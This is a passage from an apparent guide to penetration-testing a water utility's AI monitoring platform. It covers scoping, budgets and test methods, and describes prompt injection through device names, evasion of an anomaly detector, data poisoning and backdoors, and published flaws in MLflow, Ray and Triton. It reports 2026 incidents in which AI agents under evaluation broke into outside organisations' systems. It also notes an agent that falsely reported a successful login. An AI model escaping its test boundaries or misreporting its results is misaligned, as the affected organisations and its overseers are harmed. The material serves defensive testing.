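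The supplier's base model, the general language model on which the summariser runs, often falls under the same exclusion. The test therefore misses any backdoor the model arrived with and much of its general weakness to planted instructions. Testers can still find out what happens when the platform passes hostile text to the model if the scope excludes only the supplier's servers. A carelessly worded scope that excludes the whole summariser can remove indirect prompt injection from the test.

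Field devices are scattered, awkward to reach and sometimes dangerous to disturb. Testers who never touch them can still feed false readings into a copy of the message queue to see how the detector responds, but they can't judge how easily an attacker could produce those readings. Producing false readings is the first step in both evasion and poisoning through a sensor.

Training jobs cost money to run, and their output may go straight into service, so they may be left out of scope. The test then won't cover data poisoning or backdoors, even if the testers examine every server that the trained model later runs on. They might find that an outsider can write to the archive of training data, but they won't know whether altering a plausible number of readings would change the next detector trained on it.

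A ban on denial of service protects the live alarms, but it also prevents testers from checking whether a flood of false alerts could hide a real one. A loosely worded ban on "high-volume traffic" can rule out model extraction, which needs many queries. The water utility's scope could exempt queries within the scoring interface's rate limit from the denial-of-service ban.

### A scope for the water platform

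The draft below assumes that the operator rents its servers from a cloud provider and its language model from another supplier.

| Clause | Terms |
|---|---|
| Live targets | Console, scoring interface, cloud settings, archive, model registry and inference server |
| Targets on a copy | Message queue, current detector, alert rules and summariser, with two spare gateways on a bench |
| Exclusions | Installed sensors, pumps and their controls; the training job; both suppliers' own systems |
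| Accounts | Operator accounts at two invented utilities, one administrator account on the copy, one scoring key |
| Allowed | On live targets, proving that access is possible; on the copy, also false readings, planted text and changes to models |
| Forbidden | Changing live readings, thresholds, alerts or models; overloading live services; reading more of a real utility's data than proof requires |
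| Hours | Live targets on weekdays from 9:00 to 16:00, with an engineer on call; the copy at any time |
| Stop conditions | An unexplained live alarm, signs of a real intruder, or contact with an unlisted address; only the operator's security manager can restart the test |
| Data | Testers encrypt everything they collect and delete it within 30 days of the retest |
| Contacts | Two people on each side, and the control room |
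| Retest | One, within 60 days of the report |

The testing firm assigns one tester at a time, so ten working days provide ten tester-days. PTES recommends adding 20% to any estimate to allow for network failures and meetings about serious findings. Eight days of planned work therefore become 9.6, which just fits within the ten available.

| Work | Tester-days |
|---|---|
| Console and separation between utilities | 2.5 |
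| Gateways and message queue | 1.5 |
| Cloud settings, archive, registry and inference server | 1.5 |
| Summariser: planted text in device names and fault notes | 1 |
| Detector: disguised readings on the copy | 1 |
| Scoring interface and keys | 0.5 |
| Interruptions and removal of test accounts and data | 2 |

The console gets the largest share of testing time because a failure there exposes every utility at once. Half a day on the scoring interface is enough to check whether one utility's key gives access to another's data and whether the rate limit holds, but not to try to copy the detector.

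Suppose the firm estimates five days for a poisoning trial on the training job, three for an extraction trial, three for visits to pumping stations and one for an overload test on the copy. With the eight days already planned, the total is 20, or 24 with the allowance for interruptions, but the operator has bought only 10. The contract therefore excludes poisoning and extraction before testing begins, even if nobody considers them unimportant, because they take the longest and need the most preparation.

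The operator could rotate the scope, as ilert does, and spend most of next year's test on training. Rotation works well for code that changes slowly, but with monthly retraining, a three-year cycle would put 36 detectors into service between examinations of the training job. It would be better to buy five more days of testing, or to spend less time on the console in a year when its code has barely changed.

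### Boundaries that exist only on paper

Three AI companies disclosed failures in 2026 that show what can happen when people rely on a boundary without checking it. During tests of their hacking ability, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by using software tools) reached real organisations' systems. These tests evaluated models, not customers' systems, but like independent penetration tests, they depended on an outside testing company and an agreed boundary.

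According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which its models had gained unauthorised access, affecting three organisations. The instructions set no limits on where the models could look and stated that they had no internet access. The connection was actually open, and neither Anthropic nor its evaluation partner, Irregular, knew this until the review in July, although the earliest incident dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed anything.

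In August, Meta disclosed a similar case and attributed it to a misconfiguration by Irregular, which replied that this was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, again during a test that Irregular ran. An unnamed source said that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Irregular says it has since fixed the known issues on its side.

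All of these cases involved one evaluator's environment, so they are weak evidence of how often boundaries fail elsewhere. They are better evidence that a single error can go unnoticed for months at several well-funded clients, each of which presumably thought that someone had checked. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The company now asks evaluators to block internet access by default, verify this before every evaluation, state what is in and out of scope, and monitor runs live. It also asks them to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false.

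Technical barriers can also fail. The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* contrasts these configuration errors with an OpenAI case, in which an agent exploited an unknown vulnerability to reach the internet. This is a reason to have the traffic watched by someone who can cut the connection.

The water platform's operator can apply most of this with little effort. A firewall in front of the testers' machines should allow only the addresses in the scope. The copy should have no route to the live network and should connect externally only to the language model's supplier. Before testing starts, an engineer should try to reach a forbidden address from inside the copy and confirm that the attempt fails. The engineer should also check that a maintenance ticket drafted on the copy can't reach a real repair crew.

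## How is the test carried out, and by whom?

The test can start once the operator has confirmed that the copy is isolated. Scarfone and colleagues divide a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Planning is the paperwork that sets the scope, and nobody touches a system during this stage. Reporting runs alongside the other stages, because testers keep logs and brief the client from the beginning. The retest follows weeks later, when the owner has had time to make repairs. A platform with trained models goes through the same stages, with extra work in each.

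### Planning and discovery

A tester can plan a test of ordinary software from a list of machines and accounts, but for a trained model they also need to know what went into it. *Offensive Security for AI Systems* (Harguess and Ward, 2025) calls an inventory of this information an AI bill of materials. It covers data sources, training sets, models with their versions and settings, the programs that compute features, and every interface. At the water platform, the detector's entry would give the date of the last retraining, the 90-day window, the 20 features and the software library that fits the model. The summariser's entry would name the supplier and model version, and list every text field the model reads, such as device names and fault notes. These fields are easy to forget because they don't appear on a network diagram.

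The testers use the inventory to build a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want and which route they would take. Scarfone and colleagues say tests should reproduce both the likeliest attacks and the most damaging ones, including malicious acts by administrators. The water platform's testers might consider a contractor who hides water theft by tampering with a gateway, a competitor who wants a copy of the detector, and an administrator with a grudge. They will have to choose which attacks to test because they have only ten days.

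Discovery begins with gathering information and scanning. Testers then compare their findings with databases of known flaws and with their own experience. Manual comparison is slow, but Scarfone and colleagues note that it can turn up new or obscure weaknesses that scanners miss. Manual comparison matters more with AI components because a database may well list a flaw in the library used to train a detector, but it has no entry for a detector that the operator trained last month.

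Harguess and Ward suggest that testers look for anomalies in the training data, check whether model files are signed, find out who is allowed to start a retraining, and look for debugging interfaces that expose details of the model. Nearly all of these checks require read access to the registry and the archive, which a tester with only a console account doesn't have.

Testers should confirm that the controls work under normal conditions before attacking anything, as OWASP's *AI security testing* recommends. OWASP is a non-profit whose volunteers write free guides to software security, and this guide is part of its AI Exchange. The advice is about AI agents but applies equally to a detector. If an undisguised leak raises no alarm on the test copy, testers can't tell whether a disguised leak went undetected because of the disguise.

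### The attack stage

In the attack stage, testers try to exploit the weaknesses they suspect. A successful exploit often gives them a little more access or information rather than full control, so they return to the discovery stage with what they have gained. This loop makes the work hard to schedule.

Success in attacking a model is often a matter of degree. Harguess and Ward give the example of an input that lowers a classifier's accuracy by 10%, and leave testers to judge whether the loss matters in operation. For the water utility, a 10% loss would be a nuisance if it were spread over minor alarms, but dangerous if it were concentrated on the largest mains.

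The same attack on a language model can work once and fail the next time. OWASP asks testers to repeat each attack with the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as in production, and to report how often it succeeds. The anomaly detector will normally give identical readings the same score, so the tester has to vary the readings.

OWASP also recommends testing an agent's permissions without going through the model. The tester sends a forbidden request straight to the ticket system, using the summariser's account. If the system accepts it, only the summariser's instructions prevent misuse, and planted text may get around them.

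Like Sinha and colleagues, Harguess and Ward want expertise in both security and machine learning. Harguess and Ward's reason is that a tester may have to train a stand-in for the target model. On the water platform, two specialists could share the single tester's work. A network specialist could take the 5.5 days on the console, gateways and servers, and a machine-learning specialist the 2.5 days on the summariser, detector and scoring interface.

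### Which documents testers work from

Several newer documents cover trained models, which the guide by Scarfone and colleagues leaves out, but some of these documents contain no tests.

| Document | What it gives a tester | Main use at the water platform |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | A catalogue of attacks on AI systems | Threat model |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026 | A ranked list of risks | Priorities for the summariser |
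| OWASP AI Testing Guide v1 | Test cases in four layers | Choosing tests |
| OWASP AI Security Verification Standard | Requirements to verify one by one | Checking controls |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Test procedures, including one for evasion with a fail criterion | Testing the detector and summariser |

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a record of how attackers target machine-learning systems. Once the inventory is complete, Harguess and Ward use ATLAS to look up attacks on similar models. Testers can use it to choose which attacks to try, but it provides no threshold for deciding whether the water detector has withstood them.

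The 2026 Top 10 is also a list of threats, which its contributors checked against expert opinion and thousands of real incidents, according to the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026). Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity, quoted in the announcement, says that expert opinion and incident data matched most clearly on "Excessive Agency", now in third place. This is when a model has more tools or permissions than its task needs, so the water platform's testers have good reason to look at what the summariser can do with tickets. However, incident data is biased towards problems that people notice, and a suppressed alert is hard to notice. The list also covers only applications built on language models, so it does not help with testing the anomaly detector.

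OWASP (2025) published version 1 of its AI Testing Guide, a set of repeatable test cases, on 26 November 2025. The guide's repository holds 32 tests: 14 for the application, seven for the model, six for the infrastructure and five for the data. The guide covers trustworthiness in general, so some tests deal with bias, toxic output or explainability, which a penetration tester would normally leave out. The contract should name individual tests, because the layer names can mislead a buyer. Testing for poisoned training sets comes under the model layer, for example, and testing for model extraction under the application layer. The five data tests cover exposure of training data, exfiltration, diversity, harmful content and consent, so a utility that ordered "the data layer" would not get a poisoning test.

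The AI Security Verification Standard from OWASP is closer to a checklist. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, worded to suit yes-or-no answers. One requires testers to verify that the credentials identifying an AI agent rotate on a defined schedule. Each requirement belongs to one of three levels, and OWASP recommends the third for critical infrastructure, which would include a water network. Checking all 191 in ten days would mean about 19 a day and leave no time for other work, so testers would have to select from them. Checking a requirement of this kind usually establishes only that a control exists. Testers need an attack procedure to find out whether the control would withstand a determined attacker.

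### One test case in full

The AI Exchange's evasion test is a good example of such a procedure, because it says exactly when a system fails.

The tester first decides which false inputs are feasible. An attacker must be able to produce the input, and it must be close enough to normal that no other control, human or automatic, would catch it. At the water platform, the tester might allow changes to readings from two gateways, since a thief could plausibly reach two street cabinets. The tester would rule out pressures that the pipes could not hold or that contradict neighbouring sensors. The operator also has to say which effects are unacceptable, such as a burst main that raises no alarm for an hour.

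Next, the tester searches for a feasible input that has an unacceptable effect. OWASP describes four kinds of search:

- using the model's own parameters
- using only the model's outputs
- attacking a substitute model trained for the same task, and trying the results on the real one
- making changes that knowledge of the field suggests might work

The tester can stop as soon as one search succeeds, and can skip the search that uses the model's parameters if a real attacker is unlikely to obtain them. At the water platform, if the tester copied the model file from the registry during the conventional part of the test, an attacker could do the same, so the search with parameters is realistic. It therefore makes sense to attack the registry before the detector.

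If it is unclear whether an input is feasible, the tester checks separately, perhaps by sending the false readings through a spare gateway to see if they arrive unchanged. The system fails if the tester finds even one feasible input with an unacceptable effect. The operator must then add defences, and the tester repeats the test. OWASP also calls for testing ordinary inputs, to make sure a new defence against disguised leaks doesn't cause too many false alarms in the control room.

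OWASP illustrates the procedure with a system that estimates a horse's age from a picture. The tester first searches using only the system's outputs and finds errors, but they are all either infeasible or harmless. The tester then trains a substitute model on a database of horse pictures and finds several inputs that fool both models, one of which causes harm. The system therefore fails the test, though it would have passed if the tester had stopped after the first search.

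That example also shows that the value of a pass depends on how long the tester searched. The search should last as long as a realistic attacker would keep trying, which in OWASP's example is several days. The water platform's scope allows one day for testing the detector. A harmful input found in that day is solid evidence of a weakness. If the tester finds none, the report should state that one person searched for one day.

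### What a finding looks like

Scarfone and colleagues say that the report at the end of a test generally describes the weaknesses, rates their risk and explains how to reduce it. An engineer who wasn't at the test should be able to understand and repeat each finding. The two example findings below are invented.

| Field | Registry | Summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The registry accepts model files without a signature | The summariser obeys instructions hidden in device names |
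| Access needed | An account that can write to the registry | An account that can rename a device |
| Evidence | Live settings show no signature check; the copy loaded an altered model | In 7 of 20 runs on the copy, a burst main appeared as routine maintenance |
| Effect | An attacker can replace the detector for every utility | Staff may respond late to a serious alert |
| Severity | Critical | High for large mains, medium elsewhere |
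| Remedy | Refuse unsigned files | Show the original alert beside the summary and keep its priority fixed |

Refusing unsigned files fixes the vulnerability in the registry. The remedy for the summariser leaves the model as easy to deceive as before and only limits the damage, which is often the best an operator can do.

### Why software severity scores fit badly

Testers commonly rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). It scores each flaw from 0 to 10, based on how an attacker reaches the flaw, what access the attack needs, and how badly the attack harms the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The registry finding fits this scheme well.

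The summariser finding does not fit CVSS well. CVSS has only coarse categories for an attack that doesn't always work, so a 35% success rate is hard to express. It is also unclear what the attack harms in CVSS terms, because the alert is still in the database, unaltered and available, and only the summary is wrong. The real harm depends on which pipe has burst and whether anyone reads past the first line. CVSS lets owners adjust a score for local circumstances like these, but here they determine almost all of the severity.

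OWASP proposes other factors for AI agents: how much the system can do on its own, whether the effect persists across sessions, whether it can spread to other agents, and whether anyone can reverse it. The water summariser only drafts tickets, so it would rate low on autonomy, but nobody can reverse an hour of flooding. For prompt injection, OWASP considers the harm, the likelihood of the attack, and whether alerts would bring a timely response. It warns against dismissing a severe outcome just because it seldom appeared in the test.

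These factors have no weights or formula, so two competent testers could rank the same finding differently. Accepting that is probably better than forcing a numerical score onto a model finding. The report can give CVSS scores for the software flaws. For the model flaws, it can state the success rate, the conditions and the effect in terms control-room staff would recognise. The operator can then rank the model flaws with the testers present.

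### The letter and the retest

The full report contains enough detail to repeat the attacks, so the operator has good reason to restrict it. The summary letter for customers is usually a page or two long and gives the dates, the scope, the number of findings at each severity and the result of the retest. The water platform's letter might list one critical and four medium findings, with the critical one fixed. A utility couldn't tell from the letter that the language model still follows instructions placed in device names some of the time, or that nobody tried to poison the training data.

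OWASP asks testers of AI agents to list the threat categories they did not test and treats these gaps as findings. The letter should include that list because it would inform customers a great deal without helping attackers much. The full report should also include failed attempts. Scarfone and colleagues ask testers to report both successful and unsuccessful tactics when they try to deceive staff. This is at least as useful when testing models, since an attempt may fail only because the tester ran out of time.

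The registry is easy to retest, because the tester only has to submit an unsigned file and check whether the registry refuses it. The summariser needs the same repeated runs as before, and even 20 clean runs can't prove that the weakness has gone. The detector is harder, because the operator will probably have retrained it by then. If a disguised leak now raises an alarm, the cause might be the repair or the new training data. The operator should keep the old model file, so that the tester can try the attack on the old detector with and without the repair.

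### AI agents as testers

AI agents can now do some of this testing without a human operator. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which ten professionals and several AI agents tested a live university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers counted up to ten hours of work from each and scored every valid finding for technical difficulty and severity. Their own agent, ARTEMIS, which they ran in two versions, uses one model to assign tasks to others and supervise them, and a separate module to check findings before submission.

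| Tester | Reports submitted | Valid | Overall place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 1 |
| ARTEMIS, several supervisor models | 11 | 82% | 2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | 7 |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 11 |

The stronger version of ARTEMIS made nine valid findings, while two professionals made 13 each. Three of the existing agents found nothing because two refused the task and one stalled.

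The agents raised more false alarms than people did. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with default passwords, when the server had only sent it back to the login page. It also had trouble with graphical interfaces and missed a way to take over a Windows machine that 80% of the professionals found. But it broke into an old server that none of the humans did. They gave up when their browsers refused to open the server's outdated web page. When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once, so it could exploit the flaws but had not looked in the right places.

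Lin and colleagues emphasise cost. Their abstract mentions second place and a price of $18 an hour, but these belong to different versions of the agent. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, against the $60 that the researchers give for a professional, and the $18 version came seventh. Neither version's cost includes the researcher who watched each agent throughout, ready to stop it, or the IT employee who monitored the network.

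The study has other limits. Ten hours is short compared with a typical test of one or two weeks, and the IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked. The sample was too small for statistical tests. Developers have released much stronger models since the 2025 ones used in the study, so the results probably understate what agents can find today.

Together the ten human professionals found 49 different flaws, most of which only one or two of them noticed. Even the most productive tester found only 13, about 27% of the total. The network was large and time was short, but this is still a strong reason not to treat one tester's clean report as proof that little is wrong.

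For the water platform, agents make frequent testing affordable. A ten-hour run after each monthly retraining, at $59 an hour, would cost $7,080 a year. Paying a person $60 an hour to supervise the runs would add $7,200, not including the work of sorting out false alarms. The runs need supervision because the platform controls where repair crews go, and especially because agents at several AI companies have strayed into outside systems during tests. The runs could do some of the scanning, so the human testers could spend more of their ten days on the models.

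AI agents would not replace the work on the models. The flaws that Lin and colleagues describe are in servers, web applications and email, not in trained models, so a buyer can't tell from the study whether an agent would find a way to hide a leak from an anomaly detector. For that task, somebody who knows the pipes must also decide which readings are feasible and which missed alarms are unacceptable.

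### How long a result stays true

Scarfone and colleagues describe an assessment as a snapshot of security at one point in time. On a monitoring platform, some parts of the assessment go out of date faster than others.

The registry finding will stay true until somebody changes the registry. A clean result there is less durable, because a new administrator account or a relaxed setting can invalidate it, and researchers may soon publish a flaw in a library that looked safe during the test. Results for the summariser hold until its supplier updates the model, which may happen without any action by the operator. Results for the detector go out of date fastest. Three months after the test, its 90-day training window has moved on completely, so the detector in service shares no training data with the one the tester attacked. The code is the same and the input limits may be too, so an old evasion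 result is still a reasonable guide to what to try, but nobody has tested the current detector.

The UK Code's rule on testing major updates leaves "major" largely to the developer's judgement, but a contract can be more precise. The water platform's contract could require new tests whenever the operator changes the detector's features or training window, switches language models, or gives the summariser a new permission. An ordinary monthly retraining would trigger only a less laborious check, of the kind Scarfone and colleagues advise running between penetration tests. For example, the operator could replay last year's successful attacks against each new detector before it goes into service. The testers have already devised these attacks, so the replay can run automatically as long as the contract lets the operator keep their test inputs.

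## Which weaknesses do testers find in machine-learning pipelines?

Penetration test reports are usually confidential, so the best public evidence comes from researchers and maintainers who publish flaws in tools that many pipelines share. Most of these flaws are ordinary, such as a missing login, a key left in a file, or a server that loads any model file it finds. Many of the tools were first built for experiments on private networks, and their default settings are still better suited to that use than to a service that monitors water mains.

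Scanners consult a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), in which a published flaw normally gets a number. A mistake that exists at only one company, such as an archive that every employee can edit, is not in the catalogue, so testers have to find it by reading settings and trying things out.

### Message queues and storage

Engineers often set up a message queue without a login on a private network, because this makes the first few sensors easier to connect. The network later grows to include devices such as a contractor's laptop and a gateway in a street cabinet. Anyone on the network can then read every customer's data. If the queue also accepts messages from anyone, an intruder can send false readings that appear to come from any sensor.

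The water platform's scope allows tests of the queue only on the copy. The tester connects a spare gateway, sends one labelled reading under another gateway's name, and checks whether it arrives. The operator fixes the weakness by giving each gateway its own credential and rejecting readings sent under any other name. A thief who breaks into a cabinet can still falsify that gateway's readings, but not those of all 4,000 sensors.

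Storage permissions tend to loosen over time as people make exceptions. Someone shares a folder with a consultant and forgets about it, or gives a program full rights because narrower ones caused an error. Read access exposes customers' data, but write access is worse on a platform that trains models on stored data, because an intruder can change past readings before the next training job uses them, or change a model file directly.

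To prove read access, the tester can open a file that the operator planted for the purpose. The permission settings are enough to prove write access to the live archive. The operator should keep readings, training data and models in separate stores and give each program access only to what it uses. Harguess and Ward also suggest checking that stored datasets are encrypted. Encryption protects the data on a stolen disk, but not from a program that has permission to read it.

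### Notebooks and experiment trackers

Data scientists do much of their work in notebooks, documents that mix text with code that can be run from a web browser. A notebook server runs whatever its user types, so a server without a login gives any visitor control of the machine and access to the data its owner was using. A tester can prove this by running a command that prints the machine's name. The owner should add a login, keep the server off shared networks and shut it down when nobody is using it.

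An experiment tracker records each attempt to train a model, including the settings, results and often the model file. MLflow, a widely used open-source tracker, also includes a model registry. MLflow requires a login only if the operator turns this on, according to its *Authentication with Username and Password*.

Until February 2026, turning on password protection still left part of an MLflow server open. CrowdSec's *MLflow Authentication Bypass (CVE-2026-2652)* traces the flaw to MLflow's use of two web frameworks. In one common configuration, the password check for the newer framework covered only one group of addresses. It had no rule for other addresses, so it let those requests through. Administrators saw a login page and could reasonably assume the server was safe, but someone without a password could list, start and cancel jobs, or add false entries to the records of model behavior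 that teams use to judge whether a model works.

MLflow's maintainers released the fix in version 3.10.0 on 20 February, but the CVE entry appeared on 15 May, 84 days later. A scanner that relied on CVE entries would not have flagged an unpatched server during that time. CrowdSec recorded the first attack on 20 July and counted 352 attempts from 129 addresses over 17 days. CrowdSec sells protection against such attacks, and its figures cover attempts rather than confirmed break-ins. It classes 79% of them as attempts to take over infrastructure and 5% as data theft, but the published exploit only requests a list of jobs from the server, which is weak evidence of the sender's aim.

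*CVE-2026-0545* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute INCIBE, covers the same unprotected MLflow jobs and warns that an outsider may be able to run code if the operator has enabled certain job functions. Vulners' *CVE-2026-2614 Arbitrary File Read via Prompt Tag Source Validation Bypass in mlflow/mlflow* describes another access problem from the same period, which lets an outsider read files on the server in versions up to 3.9.0.

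Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Use of Default Password Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2026) describes a simpler flaw, an administrator account with a default password (CVE-2026-2635). GitLab's advisory database lists the fixed version as 3.8.0rc0, while the Zero Day Initiative, whose researcher found the flaw, lists it as 3.16.1 in an update from October 2026. An operator who installed 3.10.0 to close the login bypass would be protected from this flaw only if GitLab's listing is correct, so changing the default password is sensible either way.

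A tester can try the default password once, request the job list without logging in, and then stop. If the client wants proof that an intruder could run code, the tester can use the copy to run a job that writes one line to a log. Besides updating, the operator should put the tracker behind a private network connection and cut its storage rights to the minimum.

### Ray and the ShadowRay campaigns

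Ray is an open-source framework for spreading work across a cluster, a group of connected machines, when one machine doesn't have enough computing power. Users submit jobs through its dashboard, and a job can contain any code.

Until November 2025, Ray had no login of its own. Bishop Fox, a penetration-testing firm, rated this flaw, now CVE-2023-48022, as critical because an intruder could run commands on every machine in the cluster and might obtain its cloud credentials. Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, fixed the four other flaws that researchers reported at the same time but rejected this one. Its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argues that running other people's code is Ray's whole purpose, so owners must keep untrusted machines away from it. Anyscale also feared that a login would offer only "the facade of security" and make users careless about their networks. Still, it accepted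 that reasonable people could disagree and promised to add a login.

Attackers were already exploiting the gap. *ShadowRay 2.0* (2025), by Lumelsky and Elbaz of the security firm Oligo, describes two campaigns. Oligo disclosed the first in March 2024 and considers it the first known campaign against AI workloads. Intruders mined cryptocurrency on the clusters and stole secrets and data.

In November 2025, Oligo found a different group using the same weakness. The group submitted jobs through open dashboards, then used Ray's scheduler to run its code on every machine in a cluster. It kept its miners to about 60% of the processing power to avoid attention. It also hid its use of graphics chips, so that the dashboard showed 0% while a miner was running. The job logs were open too, and the attackers used the error messages in them to correct failed commands.

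When an intruder steals computing power to mine cryptocurrency, a detector running on the same machines may score readings late. The intruder can also use that access to run a program that tampers with the detector.

Lumelsky and Elbaz report more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Some are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and the total doesn't show how many of the rest are vulnerable. Oligo also has a product to sell. Even if only 1% were real and unprotected, that would be 2,300 clusters whose owners had missed or ignored Anyscale's warning. Anyscale was right that a login can't replace an isolated network, but that didn't justify having no login.

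In *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (2025), Saglam of Anyscale presents the promised login, which requires every request to carry a secret token. Ray added it in version 2.52.0, but users had to enable it. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 enables it by default for clusters on a single machine, although one way of starting such a cluster still produces only a warning if no token exists. Version 2.61 extends the default to all clusters. Everyone on a cluster shares the same token, which never expires.

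NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, the US government's entry for the flaw, still has the label "Disputed". Between versions 2.52.0 and 2.61, the cluster's safety depends on a setting, so the version number alone doesn't show whether it is safe. A tester can check by trying to open the dashboard without a token. As with MLflow, running a job that writes one line to a log is enough to prove code execution on a copy of the system.

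A private network doesn't always help either. In *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (2026), Saglam explains how a malicious web page could use a developer's browser to run commands through Ray on the developer's own computer. Anyscale fixed the flaw in Ray 2.52.0 on 26 November 2025. On 17 August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of exploited flaws and gave civilian federal agencies three days to deal with it.

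OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026) describes a related flaw, CVE-2026-27482, which could let a web page delete jobs or shut down the part of Ray that serves models. On a monitoring platform, that could stop the scoring. Ray 2.54.0 fixes the flaw.

### Model files that run code

Python programs often save models in a format called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can call almost any function on the machine. Whoever writes the file can therefore run code on the computer that loads it, before the model is used. The code gets the same rights as the program that loaded the file, which might be running on the inference server or a data scientist's laptop. Ray's *Security* warns that Ray relies heavily on a variant of pickle to pass objects, so the problem goes beyond model files.

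Testers usually show that a model file can run code by making one that writes a harmless line to a log when the test copy's inference server loads it. Scanners for pickle files look for suspicious calls, but an attacker may be able to disguise those calls.

The safetensors format, developed by the AI company Hugging Face, avoids the problem by storing only arrays of numbers with their names and shapes, so the file contains no instructions to run. The format suits neural networks better than some anomaly detectors, which may consist of hundreds of decision trees plus the steps that prepare the data. If the water platform uses such a detector, its operator may need another restricted format. If none is suitable, the operator can keep pickle but accept only signed files and load them in a process with few permissions.

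None of this guarantees that a model is trustworthy. A safetensors file can contain a detector that misses every leak or has a backdoor learned in training.

### Registries where anyone can replace a model

A model registry becomes a weak point when too many people and programs can change which model is in use. Small teams often allow this on purpose so that anyone can restore an old version when a new one performs badly. An intruder with access to any of those accounts can then replace the detection model. The replacement may run without errors and contain no malware, so neither a crash nor a virus scan would reveal the change.

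Testers read the live registry's permissions and try an altered model on the copy. Besides signatures, Harguess and Ward suggest looking for a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A hash is useful only if an intruder can't replace it along with the model, and many registries keep both in the same place. A signature is safer because making a new one requires a secret key, which the operator can keep elsewhere. It also helps if one person proposes a new model and another approves it, although a monthly retraining that runs overnight will need an automatic check instead of the second person's approval.

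### Inference servers: the NVIDIA Triton chain

NVIDIA's Triton is an open-source inference server that runs models from many frameworks. In 2025, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found three flaws in it that an attacker could combine. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* lists them as CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334.

The part of Triton that runs Python models exchanges data between two processes through a block of shared memory. An oversized request could cause an error message that revealed the block's private name. Another feature lets customers name a block of memory for their own inputs and outputs, but Triton didn't check that the block was theirs. An outsider without an account could use the revealed name to read and change the server's internal data, and from there possibly take over the server. Wiz withheld the details of the takeover step. Possible consequences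 include theft of the model, exposure of the data it processes, and false outputs.

Wiz reported the chain on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA released the fix in version 25.07 on 4 August, 81 days later. The three flaws were among more than a dozen that NVIDIA patched together in Triton, according to SecurityWeek's *Nvidia Triton Vulnerabilities Pose Big Risk to AI Models*. Dataconomy's *Wiz finds exploit chain in Nvidia AI inference software* (2025) reports that Wiz knew of no attacks using the chain at the time. Owners who run no Python models may still need the update, because other parts of Triton depend on its Python component.

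A tester can usually tell from the version number whether a server has the fix. If the operator wants more evidence, the tester can trigger the error message on the copy and stop there. Testers have little reason to try to take over the server, since the attempt could crash it and the remedy would be the same update.

The table below gives the state of the main fixes for these three tools.

| Component and identifier | What an intruder could do | Public since | Fix |
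|---|---|---|---|
| Ray, CVE-2023-48022 | Run code without logging in | November 2023 | Optional login from 2.52.0; on by default for all clusters from 2.61 |
| Ray, CVE-2025-62593 | Run code on a developer's computer through a web page | November 2025 | 2.52.0 |
| Ray, CVE-2026-27482 | Delete jobs or stop models through a web page | February 2026 | 2.54.0 |
| MLflow, CVE-2026-2652 | Start and read jobs despite the login | May 2026 | 3.10.0; GitHub's advisory confirms only 3.11.0 |
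| MLflow, CVE-2026-2635 | Log in as administrator with the default password | February 2026 | 3.16.1 or 3.8.0rc0, depending on the record |
| MLflow, CVE-2026-2614 | Read files on the server | 2026 | Versions after 3.9.0 |
| Triton, CVE-2025-23319, -23320 and -23334 | Possibly take over the server | August 2025 | 25.07 |

### Leaked keys

A pipeline needs many keys because each program has to prove its identity to the next. The training job has one for the archive, the tracker has one for stored models, and the summariser has one for the language model's supplier. People paste these keys into notebooks to get something working, and programs print them in logs when an error occurs. Deleting a key from the current version of a file doesn't help much if the repository keeps every earlier version.

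A leaked key is valuable to attackers because its use looks legitimate. In the second ShadowRay campaign, intruders searched the machines they entered for Amazon cloud credentials, which could have given them access to systems well beyond the cluster.

Testers who find a key can ask the cloud provider which account it belongs to and what it may do, without opening any data. The report should show only the key's last few characters, so that it doesn't leak the key again. The operator should cancel the key first, then remove it from the file. In the longer run, it is better for the cloud provider to issue each machine credentials that expire within hours, so that any left in an old log no longer work.

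### Separation between customers

The utilities on the shared console rely on the software to keep their data separate. The simplest failure occurs when the server checks that a user has logged in, but not that the requested alert belongs to their utility. The user can then read another utility's alerts by changing an identifier in the request. The tester tries this between the two invented utilities. Developers fix it by checking ownership on the server for every request, since hiding other utilities' alerts on the screen doesn't block these requests.

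Separation can also fail below the console. Ray's maintainers say it doesn't isolate jobs on the same cluster from each other, and they advise separate clusters for work that must stay apart. Many cloud services put each customer's programs in containers, which have their own files but share the host's operating system. Wiz has disclosed two flaws in NVIDIA software, CVE-2024-0132 and CVE-2025-23266, that let a program escape from its container. An intruder who escapes this way may reach other customers' programs on the same machine.

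All the utilities on the water platform share one detector, so a replaced model could affect all of them even if their alerts were perfectly separated.

### How common are these weaknesses?

Nobody has published a figure for how often testers find an open tracker or an unsigned model on a monitoring platform, and the statistics people usually quote measure something else.

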